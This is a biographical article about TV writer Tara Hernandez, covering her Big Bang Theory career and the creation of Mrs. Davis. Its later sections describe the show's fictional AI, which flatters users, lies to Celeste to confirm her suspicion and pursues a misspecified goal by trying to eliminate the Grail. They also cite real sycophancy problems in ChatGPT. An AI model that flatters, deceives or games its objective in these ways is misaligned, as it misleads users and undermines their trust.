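# Tara Hernandez: television writer and co-creator of Mrs. Davis

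## From studio intern to sitcom producer, 2010 to 2021

Tara Hernandez is an American television writer and producer, best known as the co-creator of *Mrs. Davis* (2023), a Peacock streaming series about a nun who sets out to destroy the world's most powerful artificial intelligence. Before that, she spent eleven years in network comedy on *The Big Bang Theory* and its spin-off *Young Sheldon*, rising from assistant to senior writer.

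The introduction to SlashFilm's *Mrs. Davis Co-Creator Tara Hernandez On Crafting Peacock's Wild New Sci-Fi Series* (2023) dwells on how unlikely it seemed that a writer of those two sitcoms would be behind *Mrs. Davis*. Her route through television was fairly ordinary, though, except that she hadn't wanted to work in it.

### An assistant with pitches

Hernandez graduated from Chapman University in California in 2010 with a degree in film production. She gave the fullest account of what came next in a January 2017 interview for *Alumni Spotlight*, from the university's Dodge College of Film and Media Arts. As a student she had done several internships, including one at Warner Bros. Television, which produced *The Big Bang Theory*. After graduation she got back in touch with everyone she had worked with, which led to an interview with the sitcom's showrunner, the executive producer who runs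 a series day to day. She described herself as a film snob and said that switching to television "was not a part of my plan," but she went to the interview and got the job.

The Big Bang Theory was already a hit when she joined. Chuck Lorre and Bill Prady had created it for CBS in 2007, and its third season, which ended in May 2010, drew about 14 million viewers. Prady had been a programmer, and the show grew out of stories about his former colleagues, including one who could do very difficult sums in his head but couldn't work out how to tip a waiter. Lorre and Prady changed the characters from programmers to physicists as they developed the show.

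Hernandez worked as assistant to the executive producers, who taught her how to pitch stories. After the show produced several of her pitches, she recalled, the showrunner said "let's make this official" and promoted her to staff writer, the lowest rank of writer on an American series.

Sources disagree about how long this took. Hernandez says two and a half seasons, but her IMDb profile lists her as an uncredited assistant only in 2010 and 2011, on 31 episodes. If she started at the beginning of the fourth season, which had 24 episodes, the 31st was the seventh episode of the fifth season. She has a story credit on the eighth, "The Isolation Permutation," which aired on November 3, 2011. Whoever compiled the profile probably stopped counting her as an assistant once she had a writing credit.

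But by her own account, she had pitches produced before she was promoted, so for a while she would have been an assistant with story credits. The episode credits fit this fairly well, and her version is probably right. She has four credits in the fifth season and another in December 2012, all for story. Her first credit in those two seasons for a teleplay, the script itself, is on "The Tangible Affection Proof," from February 14, 2013, about two and a half seasons after she would have started.

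TheWrap's *‘Big Bang Theory’ EP Tara Hernandez Sets 19th-Century Sitcom Pilot Order* gives a third version, loosely phrased, in which she worked her way up from assistant to writer over a "nine-year tenure." She spent nine years on the show in total, from 2010 to its end in 2019, and was a writer for most of that time.

### Six names on every script

An assistant could get a story credit partly because of how *The Big Bang Theory* was written. Most American series have a writers' room, a group that plans and revises the episodes together, whoever gets the credit for a given script. Commonly the room works out a story, one writer drafts the script alone, and the others then help sharpen the jokes. The writers of *The Big Bang Theory* drafted the scripts together as well. "Here, we write it all together," said Maria Ferrari, one of Hernandez's colleagues, in KQED's *After 12 Seasons, 'Big Bang'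 Writers Bid Farewell To Their 'Surrogate Family'*, a 2019 radio piece from NPR. They worked around a long conference table covered in *Star Wars* toys and physics books. Lorre said they sometimes left big blanks in the script for David Saltzberg, a physicist at UCLA, to fill in with plausible science.

A show where everyone writes everything at one table still has to credit individual writers on screen. American television credits distinguish the story (the plot) from the teleplay (the full script, with its scenes and dialogue). Anyone who did both can take a "written by" credit instead. On a show written by the whole table, viewers can't learn much from this distinction about who thought of what.

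"The Fish Guts Displacement," which aired on December 6, 2012, is a good example. In one plot, Howard, an engineer, goes on a fishing trip with the father-in-law he can't get along with. In the other, Sheldon, the show's most difficult physicist, has to nurse his girlfriend Amy through the flu, and she keeps pretending to be ill after she recovers because she likes the attention. Lorre, Prady and Hernandez share the story credit, and Steven Molaro, Jim Reynolds and Eric Kaplan share the teleplay credit. Officially, then, Hernandez helped work out the story but didn't write the dialogue, though the credits don't show whether she pitched either plot. If her own dates are right, she was still an assistant when the episode aired, sharing a credit with the show's two creators.

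Five years later, Hernandez had a teleplay credit instead of a story credit on "The Proposal Proposal," which opened the eleventh season on September 25, 2017. In the episode, Amy accepts Sheldon's marriage proposal. Hernandez shared the teleplay credit with Steve Holland and Ferrari, while Lorre, Kaplan and Jeremy Howe received the story credit. She had a story credit again on the next season's first episode, "The Conjugal Configuration," so the teleplay credit doesn't mean she had moved from plots to dialogue. Writers rotated between the two credits. In the seventh season (2013–14), each of the 24 episodes credits six people, three for story and three for teleplay, from the same pool of twelve.

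Counting credits is a poor way to measure Hernandez's work in a writers' room. IMDb lists her as a writer on 116 episodes of *The Big Bang Theory* and 54 of *Young Sheldon*, 170 in all, but she did not write 170 scripts by herself. Hardly anybody wrote even one *Big Bang Theory* script alone. She is credited on eleven episodes of that show's seventh season. If each script is divided equally among six credited writers, her share comes to slightly less than two scripts. That figure badly understates what she did, since a member of the room would normally have worked on the other thirteen episodes as well.

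The databases can't agree on the count anyway. The French film site AlloCiné has much lower figures, as this comparison shows:

| Series | IMDb, episodes as writer | AlloCiné, episodes as writer |
|---|---|---|
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 116 (2011–2019) | 26 (seasons 9 to 12 only) |
| *Young Sheldon* | 54 (2018–2021) | 30 (seasons 1 to 4) |

Some of the difference on *The Big Bang Theory* may come from job titles. A writer keeps a rank such as executive story editor even in weeks when she has no story or teleplay credit, and databases often list that rank under writing. This can't explain the difference on *Young Sheldon*, where IMDb lists only story, teleplay and "written by" credits, so at least one of the two must be wrong there. A cautious minimum for the total is 75, which adds AlloCiné's figures for both shows to Hernandez's 19 story or teleplay credits in the fifth, sixth and seventh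 seasons of *The Big Bang Theory* and leaves out the eighth season.

*Mrs. Davis*, an article on the Golden Globes website, gives the highest figure, stating that Hernandez had just finished writing "almost 200 episodes" of the two sitcoms. This is a generous rounding of 170, and "writing" suggests that she worked alone. The evidence supports shared writing credits on somewhere between 75 and 170 episodes.

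Hernandez's only other writing credit on IMDb from these years is for the story of a 2015 episode of *Henry Danger*, a Nickelodeon comedy about a boy who becomes a superhero's sidekick. It is her only sitcom credit there outside the *Big Bang* franchise. The profile also shows three award nominations but not what they were for. In the 2017 interview, Hernandez said she had no awards yet, though she may already have been nominated by then.

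### Up the ranks

The usual promotions for a staff writer on an American series are to story editor, executive story editor, co-producer, producer, supervising producer, co-executive producer and finally executive producer. Some producers manage budgets and schedules, but a co-producer on a sitcom is very often a writer with a few years' experience, and the title mainly marks seniority.

Hernandez earned most of her promotions on one show, *The Big Bang Theory*. IMDb gives her producing credits on 96 episodes between 2015 and 2019, exactly the length of the show's last four seasons. *Tara Hernandez*, a page built from the volunteer-edited database TMDb, lists 14 episodes as executive story editor, then 24 each as co-producer, supervising producer and co-executive producer, with a period as producer in between. That suggests roughly one promotion a year. This general picture is plausible,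 but the source is weak and the dates don't line up perfectly, because Hernandez still called herself a co-producer in the January 2017 interview, by which time yearly promotions would have made her a full producer.

TheWrap calls Hernandez an executive producer of *The Big Bang Theory* in both its headline and its first sentence, apparently in error. The studio's own announcement, Warner Bros.'s *"Mrs. Davis" Receives New Series Order from Peacock* (2021), lists her as co-executive producer, one rank lower, on both sitcoms. The speaker biography on SXSW's *Tara Hernandez*, from the 2023 festival, does too, but its wording is so close to the studio's that it is hardly independent evidence. IMDb also lists co-executive producer as her highest rank on either show. The studio employed her and had no reason to understate her title, so co-executive producer is the one to use. She later became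 an executive producer on *Mrs. Davis*, which may have caused the confusion.

*Young Sheldon* follows Sheldon as a boy in Texas. Hernandez wrote for it from 2018 to 2021, so she worked on both shows during the last season of *The Big Bang Theory*. AlloCiné also credits her on four episodes of the first season, which it dates to 2017, but that season ran into the spring of 2018, so the dates are compatible. IMDb lists her as producer and then co-executive producer across 71 episodes. Apart from the one episode of *Henry Danger*, all her professional writing up to the end of this period was for these two shows.

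In 2017, about halfway through her rise from intern to producer, Hernandez advised film students to do their best at whatever job they had. She told Dodge College of Film and Media Arts that nobody was likely to let them direct a studio feature straight out of college, but people would notice good work in a small post. Much of her other advice was about getting along with others. One executive had told her to be nice and honest. Another had told her always to take an interest in the boss's children, and was suspicious of anyone who came into the office and ignored the family photographs. She reckoned that success was 15% luck, 23% talent and 62% not being a jerk, though she used a ruder word. This was partly a joke, but it makes sense from someone who wrote every script at a table with the same dozen people. She also admitted that she was still scared all the time about what came next, and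 that having a job had made it worse because she now had rent and a car payment to worry about.

She also asked any student who did manage to sell a pilot right out of school to hire her. A pilot is a trial episode that a network usually orders before deciding whether to order a series. CBS has since ordered one from Hernandez, but the first series she created didn't need one. On May 27, 2021, Peacock announced a straight-to-series order for ten episodes of *Mrs. Davis*, meaning that it committed to a full season without seeing a pilot. Hernandez would be showrunner and executive producer, and would write the series with Damon Lindelof, the co-creator of *Lost* and *The Leftovers*. Peacock called it a drama series at the time. In May 2023, TheWrap reported, the show switched to the Emmy category for limited series, which tell a complete story in one season.

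According to the same announcement, Hernandez and Lindelof both had overall deals with Warner Bros. Television. Under an overall deal, a studio pays a writer for exclusive rights to the work they develop over a set period. Nobody has published the terms of Hernandez's deal, but a similar one from the previous week gives some idea of them. Warner Bros. (2021) described its agreement with Kaley Cuoco, who had played Penny on *The Big Bang Theory* and had since become a producer, as exclusive and multiyear, with Cuoco's company developing new programmes for streaming, cable and broadcast television. By the Golden Globes account, Hernandez had sent the studio a script about a nun just after finishing her work on the two sitcoms. Such a deal meant the studio would pay her to create her own shows.

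## How Hernandez and Lindelof created Mrs. Davis

The nun script that Hernandez sent to Warner Bros. was titled *Mercy House*, and its premise is much bleaker than those of her sitcoms. In The Daily Beast's *Nuns, Nazis, and Magic*, she and Lindelof describe a world where everyone knows from birth the exact date they will die. Children with early dates often end up at an orphanage run by nuns. In Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Pits a Nun vs. a God-like AI*, Lindelof remembered that the children had the dates stamped on the soles of their feet. The nuns find some humor in this, and Hernandez said she used the script to ask whether that made sense in such a dark world.

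Hernandez wrote a story about people who know exactly when they will die. She told SlashFilm that she wrote it when she knew *The Big Bang Theory* was going to end, and that it reflected how she felt about finishing the show.

Lindelof had just made *Watchmen* for HBO and no longer wanted to be a showrunner. He told Den of Geek that athletes can retire and become coaches, and that he wanted to do something similar. According to Vulture's *‘If That App Existed, It Would Replace God’*, he asked Warner Bros., HBO and the talent agencies for scripts by people with television experience who had never run a show and were "crazy enough to want to." He estimates he got about 150. He wanted a break from the hours and dark material, and said in Broadcasting & Cable's *‘Mrs. Davis’ Hatched From ‘Creative Blind Date’* that he was also afraid of telling the same story over and over.

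Lindelof saw Hernandez's years in sitcoms as an advantage. He had started out on network crime dramas, and he complained to The Daily Beast about new writers who want to break television's formula when they have only ever watched television. He compared them to someone who tries to change the recipe for chicken cacciatore after only ever eating it. In Awards Radar's *The Cast and Executive Producers of ‘Mrs. Davis’* (2023), he recalled that the industry thought of him as a cop-show writer until he told the producer J.J. Abrams that he was into other things too, which led to *Lost*. He wanted to find another writer who liked the kind of work they were known for but wanted to do something different.

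Broadcasting & Cable reports that the script Lindelof read was for *Mrs. Davis* itself, which is almost certainly a mix-up. He told the magazine that the script should have been depressing but was "weird and funny," and he told Awards Radar nearly the same thing about the script with nuns and dying children. Hernandez also describes a separate, earlier script. Lindelof supports her account in /Film's *Damon Lindelof On Mrs. Davis, The State Of Streaming, And More*, where he says the two of them wrote the first episode of *Mrs. Davis* together on spec, meaning nobody had commissioned it.

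Susan Rovner, then an executive at Warner Bros., met Hernandez about *Mercy House* and told her that she had to meet Lindelof. Hernandez was sitting on a swing on the set of *Young Sheldon* when she heard that he wanted to see her, and she thought it was a joke. The Golden Globes account, which says she had already finished both sitcoms, therefore places the end of her work on them a little too early. She and Lindelof bonded at his office over his replica of Pee-wee Herman's bicycle and left things open-ended. Hernandez told SlashFilm that the pandemic hit the next day.

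### An app that would tell them what to do

Two weeks into California's shutdown in the spring of 2020, Hernandez and Lindelof got back in touch and began having long phone calls while walking around their own neighborhoods. Lindelof liked Hernandez's writing but didn't want to make another dark series during a frightening time, and she agreed that *Mercy House* was too dark. They kept the nuns and the setting about five minutes in the future, but dropped the doomed orphans.

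*Mrs. Davis* kept one part of the old premise. Some people agree to die on a set date in return for wings, the visible reward that users otherwise earn by completing tasks for the AI. The eventual explanation for these dates is much sillier than anything in *Mercy House*.

Vulture reports that Hernandez and Lindelof wanted the show's nuns to be radical and joyful instead of strict. Hernandez, who loves *The Sound of Music*, thought of her heroine, Sister Simone, as Maria running on the hilltop. She also watched *God Is the Bigger Elvis*, a documentary about Dolores Hart, who acted opposite Elvis Presley and then gave up her career to enter a convent. In WVXU's *Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof on creating the Peacock series 'Mrs. Davis'*, Hernandez said that she responds to characters with a passion and that, after years of writing about physicists devoted to science, she was curious about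 women devoted to God. She was also aware of how little most people know about nuns. When she and Lindelof collected pictures for their pitch, they found as many of sexualized or Halloween nuns as of real ones.

The idea for the nun's enemy came from the rest of the conversation, which was mostly about the virus. Hernandez and Lindelof kept asking each other whether to disinfect groceries, where to find toilet paper and what their doctor friends were saying. Lindelof told Vulture that Hernandez wished for "an app we could click on that would tell us what to do." Within half an hour, he said, they had decided that the nuns should fight that app, because if it existed it would end up replacing God.

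The Daily Beast attributes the original idea to Lindelof instead. Vulture has the better evidence, since it quotes Lindelof crediting someone else, while The Daily Beast only paraphrases. Hernandez doesn't claim the idea for herself in Den of Geek, where she says "we" throughout. Whoever thought of it first, the AI villain began as something two worried people would have liked to have. Hernandez told Broadcasting & Cable that they wanted a story about being too addicted to technology in which the technology might also bring people joy.

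### Selling a story with an ending

After a couple of months, Hernandez and Lindelof gave Rovner what Hernandez called a "baby pitch," to find out whether to pursue the idea. Rovner told them to develop it further. Besides the first script, they prepared a presentation covering the whole season, a possible finale and some ideas for later seasons. Lindelof contrasted this with *Lost* in 2004, when all the effort went into the pilot and the writers figured out the rest after the network picked up the show.

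Hernandez particularly wanted to have the ending before they pitched the series. She told SlashFilm that viewers of such a strange show could easily suspect the writers were making it up as they went along, and that nobody would want to watch people search for the Holy Grail for four seasons. She also loves films and stories that come to a close. This was the opposite of how she had learned to work, as the writers of *The Big Bang Theory* didn't need to know how it would end when they started.

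She also had a practical reason, which she gave Germain Lussier in *How Damon Lindelof and Tara Hernandez Found the Line With Mrs. Davis*. She thought even eight episodes were a lot to ask of people who had so much else to watch, so they should get a proper conclusion. The plan left room for more seasons, presumably about something other than the Grail, but didn't depend on them.

By the time the full pitch was ready, Rovner had moved from Warner Bros. Television to NBCUniversal, which owns Peacock. Warner Bros. can sell its series to other companies' channels and streaming services, so she could now try to buy the project she had encouraged in her old job. Hernandez recalled that this was one of Rovner's first priorities at NBCUniversal. Rovner had to compete for it. The Warner Bros. announcement of May 2021 refers to a "highly competitive situation," and Primetimer's *Damon Lindelof to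 explore faith vs technology*, summarizing The Hollywood Reporter, describes a bidding war among several outlets.

Peacock ordered ten episodes, but the series has eight, and nobody involved seems to have explained the difference publicly. Lindelof had already cut *Watchmen* from ten episodes to nine because one of the last four would have been filler, as he explained in /Film's *Why 'Watchmen' Was 9 Episodes Instead Of 10, According To Damon Lindelof*. *Mrs. Davis*, a story with a fixed ending, could well have been shortened for the same reason. Money or scheduling could also explain it, and there is no good evidence either way.

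### Who was in charge

In interviews, Lindelof presented Hernandez as the one in charge. "It's Tara's vision; she's the showrunner," he said in CinemaBlend's *Lost Co-Creator Damon Lindelof On Being Able To Poke Fun*. He told WVXU that he wanted to build an airplane for her to pilot, and she replied that he had been "the best flight attendant." They had agreed that Simone would never lose or question her faith, and Lindelof said in Bennett's *Jesus?! 'Mrs. Davis' creators Tara Hernandez & Damon Lindelof* that Hernandez never wavered on this. He joked that after that, he just had to learn to write Simone to Hernandez's specifications.

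People who worked on the production describe something closer to having two bosses. Xavier Dolléans, the French cinematographer on episodes 3 and 4, told Jonathan Bensimhon in *Interview with Xavier Dolléans, AFC* that he took Lindelof to be the showrunner when he joined. He had to send questions about the script to both Lindelof and Hernandez, and the crew showed them both photographs of the sets, costumes and props. They also held "tone meetings" to agree on how serious or silly each scene should be. The production designer, writing in *Perspective* (2023), likewise remembers a job interview with Hernandez, Lindelof and the director Owen Harris. Lindelof was clearly a hands-on coach. This doesn't contradict Hernandez's title, but it makes it hard to credit particular decisions to her alone.

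Lindelof credits Hernandez with building the writers' room. He told Lussier that she had assembled people who would not "rubber-stamp our ideas." Hernandez told Collider that they had hired writers from different backgrounds, who found different things funny or moving. Lindelof judged an idea by whether it made all eight or nine people in the room sit up. He and Hernandez set homework, such as deciding where the Grail should be, and often the oddest answers won. In the finished series, the Grail is inside a whale, and the writers had to work out how it could have got there.

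The AI has been in use for about ten years when the story begins, and the writers needed a way to explain it to the audience. Lindelof suggested a character who had been in a coma or on a desert island. The other writers were delighted that the co-creator of *Lost*, a series about people stranded on an island, had proposed an island. He protested that he hadn't meant it literally, but they used the island anyway.

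The credits show how the scripts were shared out:

| Episode | Director | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owen Harris | Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof |
| 2 | Owen Harris | Tara Hernandez and Jason Lew |
| 3 | Alethea Jones | Alberto Roldán and Damon Lindelof |
| 4 | Alethea Jones | Noelle Viñas (story), Jonny Sun (teleplay) |
| 5 | Owen Harris | Nadra Widatalla and Jason Ning |
| 6 | Alethea Jones | Noelle Viñas and Alberto Roldán |
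| 7 | Frederick E.O. Toye | Jason Ning and Jonny Sun |
| 8 | Owen Harris | Nadra Widatalla and Chikira Bennett (story), Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof (teleplay) |

*Mrs. Davis* has nine credited writers, which fits Lindelof's count of the room. Hernandez and Lindelof each have credits on three episodes, always with a co-writer. Most episodes have two credited writers, while six was usual on *The Big Bang Theory*, so the *Mrs. Davis* credits are probably a better guide to who wrote what.

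### Comedy, science fiction and mothers

Lindelof sometimes suggested, roughly, that he supplied the science fiction and Hernandez the jokes, though that division may be too simple. He told the Golden Globes website that he came from science fiction and fantasy, while Hernandez knew the same films but was more interested in whether the two of them could make fun of them. He said he loved *Fight Club* too much to mock it, but he thought the series needed her attitude. That attitude seems to have made it into the series, where the men who resist the AI include a group of macho nerds called the Durdens, evidently named after Tyler Durden in *Fight Club*.

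Hernandez had written about a dystopia, and Lindelof asked for something lighter. Each was moving away from the work they were known for and, in a sense, toward the kind the other was known for. Hernandez told SlashFilm that *Mrs. Davis* was closer than her sitcoms to what she watched at home, and she named Steven Spielberg, Quentin Tarantino and *Indiana Jones* as influences.

Hernandez's taste was close enough to Lindelof's that she kept pitching ideas he had already used in *The Leftovers*, his HBO drama about life after two percent of the world's population suddenly vanishes. When Kelly Connolly asked about the resemblance in *How the Mrs. Davis Finale Got Its Wings*, Hernandez said it was a joke between them that she had never seen *The Leftovers*, and Lindelof insisted that she really hadn't. He let her keep a plot for Simone's ex-boyfriend, Wiley, that resembled one of his own because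 she had come up with it independently. The scene just after the AI shuts down also looks a lot like the opening disaster of *The Leftovers*, but Hernandez wrote it without him.

She gave SlashFilm a slightly different answer, saying the "real story" was that she had stopped watching *The Leftovers* because her own writing was too similar and she was afraid of copying it. This answer is more specific, and she had little reason to make it up, so she had probably seen some of the show. That makes the similarities a little less likely to be a coincidence, but they are hardly plagiarism, since Lindelof co-created both shows.

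The relationship between Simone and her mother, Celeste, was more of a departure for Lindelof. Adventure stories are full of fathers and sons, Hernandez told Connolly, but "you don't really get to see Indiana Jones and his mother." She wanted to send a mother and daughter on an adventure where they could repair some of the damage between them. Lindelof told CinemaBlend that his writing had always focused obsessively on fathers, and he was especially pleased that this series didn't. The idea also gave Hernandez her ending. Looper's *Mrs. Davis' Creators Were 'Terrified' Of This Simone & Celeste Scene* quotes her as saying the story was always heading toward a scene in which Celeste acts as the AI's proxy, repeating its words aloud to Simone.

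### Forty pianos and a giant sword

Peacock announced in March 2022 that Betty Gilpin would play the nun, according to BroadwayWorld's *Betty Gilpin to Star in Peacock's Highly Anticipated Drama Series MRS. DAVIS* (2022). Harris, who had made the *Black Mirror* episode "San Junipero," would direct the first episode. Dolléans says the crew filmed most of the series in Los Angeles between March and August 2021 and then went to Spain for episodes 3 to 5. He must mean 2022, since Harris was still looking for his own cinematographer that year.

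Dolléans puts the budget at $10 million an episode and about $100 million for all eight, but eight episodes at that rate would total $80 million. The higher total would fit ten episodes, so he may have heard a figure from before the number of episodes was cut, or he may have rounded up. Either way, it was a very large production for someone running her first series.

Harris had shot commercials in Spain, which could stand in for Scotland, England, France and the Vatican. Joe Anderson, his cinematographer, told Iain Marcks in *The A.I. and the Nun* that the opening shot took about 15 takes at the top of a steep cobbled hill in Girona, with 500 extras in period costume. Harris recalled 700 in an interview with Above the Line. Meanwhile, a second unit was filming for Jones's third episode, in which Wiley enters a contest to see who can hold on to a giant sword the longest. Lindelof told Collider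 that the writers had been looking for the stupidest competition for Wiley to prove his manhood. The crew built a sword 12 meters tall and spent six days filming around it.

In one of Hernandez's favorite scenes, from episode 2, which she wrote with Lew, the AI has filled a stretch of desert with pianos. Five days before the shoot, Anderson said, the crew learned that Christopher Nolan was planning to blow up their location for *Oppenheimer*, so they found another view of roughly the same area. They lowered 40 real pianos into place by crane and added more digitally. Hernandez told Bennett that the scene was meant to show what the AI could do. She liked that the same episode reveals Simone's husband to be Jesus, so that the audience would see a miracle from each side.

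## How the AI in Mrs. Davis works and what Hernandez has said about technology

The AI presumably got its desert full of pianos by asking people to do the work, as it does for everything else. It has no body, only an app on people's phones and a voice in their ears, and it sends users on small tasks that the series calls quests. Russell (2023) points out in *The Saints and Algorithms of Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof's "Mrs. Davis"* that the AI's apparent miracles are the labor of users doing their quests out of sight. In one building, users take shifts on an exercise bike to keep a windmill turning.

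### Praise, errands and wings

In return, users mostly get attention. The show's press notes, reprinted on the Golden Globes website, included a message in the AI's voice. The AI calls the reader "partner," admits that it uses the word to build trust and discourage independence, and compliments the reader's jeans. It offers "validation, gentle guidance, and unconditional care," and a chance to earn wings. It says that it has billions of users and only wants to make people happy. The message is a joke, but the series largely supports that last claim, since the AI has no secret plan to enslave anyone. According to Den of Geek, the AI also claims to have ended war and hunger.

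The AI keeps people interested by putting them in stories. The Los Angeles Times' *The creators of 'Mrs. Davis' have a radical idea for AI* (2023) explains that it picks "main characters" for other users to follow, and that a nun who hates it suits that role very well. It sends her after the Holy Grail because that quest is so common in the writing it learned from. Lindelof told WVXU that the idea of algorithms settling on clichés delighted him and Hernandez. He admitted that he had overused heroes with a special destiny in his own work, and thought it would be funny if the AI told everyone they were the chosen one.

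The AI sometimes lies to people to give them what they want. In episode 6, Simone learns that her mother, Celeste, once asked it whether Simone had helped her father fake his death. Simone hadn't, but Celeste wouldn't believe the truth, so the AI told her what she already suspected.

Users can see one another's wings only in the app, and the wings seem to have no use except showing off, but almost everyone wants them. Users can earn them slowly by completing quests or get them quickly, as Wiley did, by agreeing to a date of death, which the series calls an "expiration date."

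The date set for Wiley's death arrives in the last episode. He reports to a pyramid in the desert, sure that the AI is bluffing, but his handler insists that it isn't. Then he sees the roller coaster that is supposed to kill him. Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Ending Explained* traces it to the Euthanasia Coaster, a hypothetical ride that Julijonas Urbonas designed in 2010 as a doctoral student at the Royal College of Art in London. After a 1,600-foot first hill, seven shrinking loops would starve the passengers' brains of oxygen.

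Wiley survives because the expiration dates are a bluff. The AI uses them to make people see that their lives are worth something. This may be well meant, but it only works if Wiley thinks he might be about to die. The episode's director, Owen Harris, told Screen Rant that he shot the sequence through Wiley's eyes so the audience would share his fear.

### A voice the audience never hears

Simone refuses to use the app, so the AI has to speak to her through proxies wearing earpieces. In the first episode, she goes to a school and talks to it through a teacher. Nearly everyone she meets is happy to act as a proxy immediately. Viewers hear the AI's words only through these proxies, so when other users listen to it, viewers don't learn what it is saying.

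When WVXU asked what the AI sounds like, Hernandez compared it to choosing an accent for Siri. She believes it takes a different approach with each user and "presents as the voice that you personally need to hear." Lindelof said he didn't want to know. He thought it was better for the AI to speak the way God does in the Bible, where Moses tells people what God has said.

The AI is named after Hernandez's first- and second-grade teacher. In *Peacock sci-fi series 'Mrs. Davis' premieres at SXSW*, Hernandez told Dunlap (2023) that she felt like the only pupil in Mrs. Davis's class of 30 or 40. She thought of the name while the writers were discussing how an AI could give every user that kind of attention, and whether it should act like a mother or a teacher. In Rotten Tomatoes' *Betty Gilpin & Co. on Deciphering Mrs. Davis*, she said they wanted someone caring who would also "drop the hammer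 if we were stepping out of line." Lindelof also liked the idea of a teacher who could hug you when you cried and be stern when necessary.

Users in other countries call the AI Mum, Madonna or Mamá. A resistance leader complains that "nobody calls Facebook 'Doug,'" and Simone keeps correcting people who call the AI "she."

### The Holy Grail and the chicken wings

At the end of the first episode, the AI offers to shut itself down for good if Simone finds and destroys the Holy Grail. Simone blames it for her father's death and thinks it has made humanity helpless, so she agrees. She doesn't learn until the finale why it wants the Grail destroyed.

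A fault in the AI leads Simone to Joy, the programmer who wrote its original code. When Simone mentions her mother to a proxy, the proxy glitches, and the glitches eventually give her an address. She goes there and interrupts a birthday party at Joy's home.

In 2013, Joy pitched the American chicken-wing chain Buffalo Wild Wings an app that would reward people for helping one another. Primetimer describes her plan as a Trojan horse, with mutual aid inside a product everyone loves. The executives just wanted something that sold chicken, so they turned it down. Joy removed the company's name and uploaded the code to an open-source site, where anyone could copy and change it. Den of Geek presumes that other programmers then altered the code, which somehow ended up on everyone's phone.

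But Joy had also put the first page of the chain's employee handbook into the code, where it remained. It reads, "100% customer satisfaction is our Holy Grail." TVLine's *Mrs. Davis Director Breaks Down That Finale Reveal* calls this marketing copy, but Den of Geek and Johnston (2023), in *Mrs. Davis Perfected the Mystery Box Show*, both place it in the handbook. Joy thinks the AI realized it could never satisfy every customer, so it decided to take "your holy bowl out of the equation."

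If she is right, the AI mistakes a figure of speech for a fact about a cup, and when it can't reach its target, it tries to get rid of the target. The second mistake is closer to cheating than to misunderstanding. When Simone says "This is so dumb," Joy cheerfully agrees that algorithms are dumb.

AI researchers would call this a misspecified objective, meaning that a system pursues the goal its makers wrote down instead of the one they had in mind. ChatGPT had a related problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it flatter users. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which made customer satisfaction part of the goal and can favor agreeable answers. Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions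 and Promotes Dependence*, found that people trusted flattering chatbots more and were more willing to use them again. Hernandez doesn't seem to have made this comparison.

Once the restaurant is out in the open, several other odd things about the AI make sense. Connolly lists some of the hints that the writers had planted:

| In the series | At the restaurant |
|---|---|
| Users compete to earn wings | The chain sells chicken wings |
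| People who take a shortcut to wings get an expiration date | Coupons expire |
| Everyone gets a free birthday gift | Customers get a birthday treat |
| Simone has to destroy the Holy Grail | The handbook calls customer satisfaction "our Holy Grail" |

The idea of a set date of death came from *Mercy House*, so the coupon was probably a later joke to explain it. Lindelof kept trying to add blue cheese to the scripts, until he and Hernandez decided that it would reveal the secret.

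The commercial theme begins in the first scene, where a medieval battle over the Grail turns out to be part of a sneaker advertisement that its makers hoped to show during the Super Bowl. Hernandez told Connolly that the Super Bowl was a perfect fit for an app whose company advertises at such big events.

### Getting the company to agree

The writers came up with the slogan before they chose the restaurant. Lindelof told Connolly that as soon as they had a Grail quest, they had the idea of code whose holy grail is customer satisfaction. He and Hernandez are both sports fans, and they kept seeing Buffalo Wild Wings commercials during games. If he remembers correctly, the writers probably wrote the handbook sentence themselves, although they did study the chain's real employee handbook after the chain agreed to take part.

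Harris told Screen Rant that the restaurant was already part of the plan when he received the first script. Hernandez, however, said in SYFY WIRE's *The Buffalo Wild Wings Connection Explained in Mrs. Davis* that the name was a "working placeholder for a long time" and that they tried out others because they were sure the company would refuse. They could both be right if the joke was settled but it wasn't yet clear whether the show could use the name.

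According to Lindelof, he and Hernandez were more nervous about meeting Buffalo Wild Wings than they had been about pitching the series. In a statement for *Should We Be Scared of Buffalo Wild Wings?*, the company's chief marketing officer said that Lindelof called its public relations team to tell them the show would only work if they were on board, and that Warner Bros. sent them all the scripts before filming. The company agreed to a story in which it turns down the most successful technology in history because the technology doesn't sell enough chicken.

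SYFY WIRE reports that this wasn't product placement, though Peacock did give away some of the chain's gift cards on Twitter around the time of the finale. The writer who contacted the company also tried its real app, which rewarded customers for trivia and sports betting instead of good deeds and had no conversational AI.

### Why Simone still turns it off

By the end, Simone has much less reason to hate the AI, because it didn't kill her father. He worked with it to fake his own death, hid in a piano at his funeral so he could burst out, and died inside by accident. She also can't destroy the Grail out of hatred, because she has to drink from it for unselfish reasons. Her Mother Superior reminds her of the good the AI has done. Simone drinks and the Grail turns to dust. This frees Jesus from the restaurant where he has been stuck between life and death, but it also means she will never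 see him in person again.

Simone then asks Celeste to proxy for one last conversation. The AI asks whether protecting children from pain isn't "every mother's essential purpose." Simone replies that nobody can avoid pain, and that a mother's job is to help when it comes. Her case against the AI is that keeping people satisfied isn't the same as caring about them, and she no longer thinks a constantly satisfied person is doing well.

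The AI doesn't resist being switched off. Den of Geek explains that it trusts its harshest critic to judge it fairly, and in The Cinemaholic's *Mrs Davis Season 1 Finale Recap*, Joy has already assured Simone that the code will keep its side of the deal. Few villains are this easy to switch off, so the difficulty lies in Simone's decision. Looper quotes an interview in which Hernandez said the crew shot the scene twice because the choice "had to feel difficult." She summarized Simone's judgment as thanking the AI for what it had given people and telling it, "we got this now."

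The next few minutes contradict Simone. There is a car crash, someone abandons a shopping cart in a parking lot, and users around the world struggle with ordinary life without the instructions they have received for about ten years. Harris told TVLine that he gets "a little flutter of anxiety" when his phone has no signal, even when he doesn't need it.

The series ends before showing whether people recover or whether war and hunger return. In the last shot, the windmill's blades are still barely turning, although the last cyclist has stumbled out of the building. Harris told Connolly that the breeze might have caught them, which he thought could be spiritual, or that the cause could be more mechanical.

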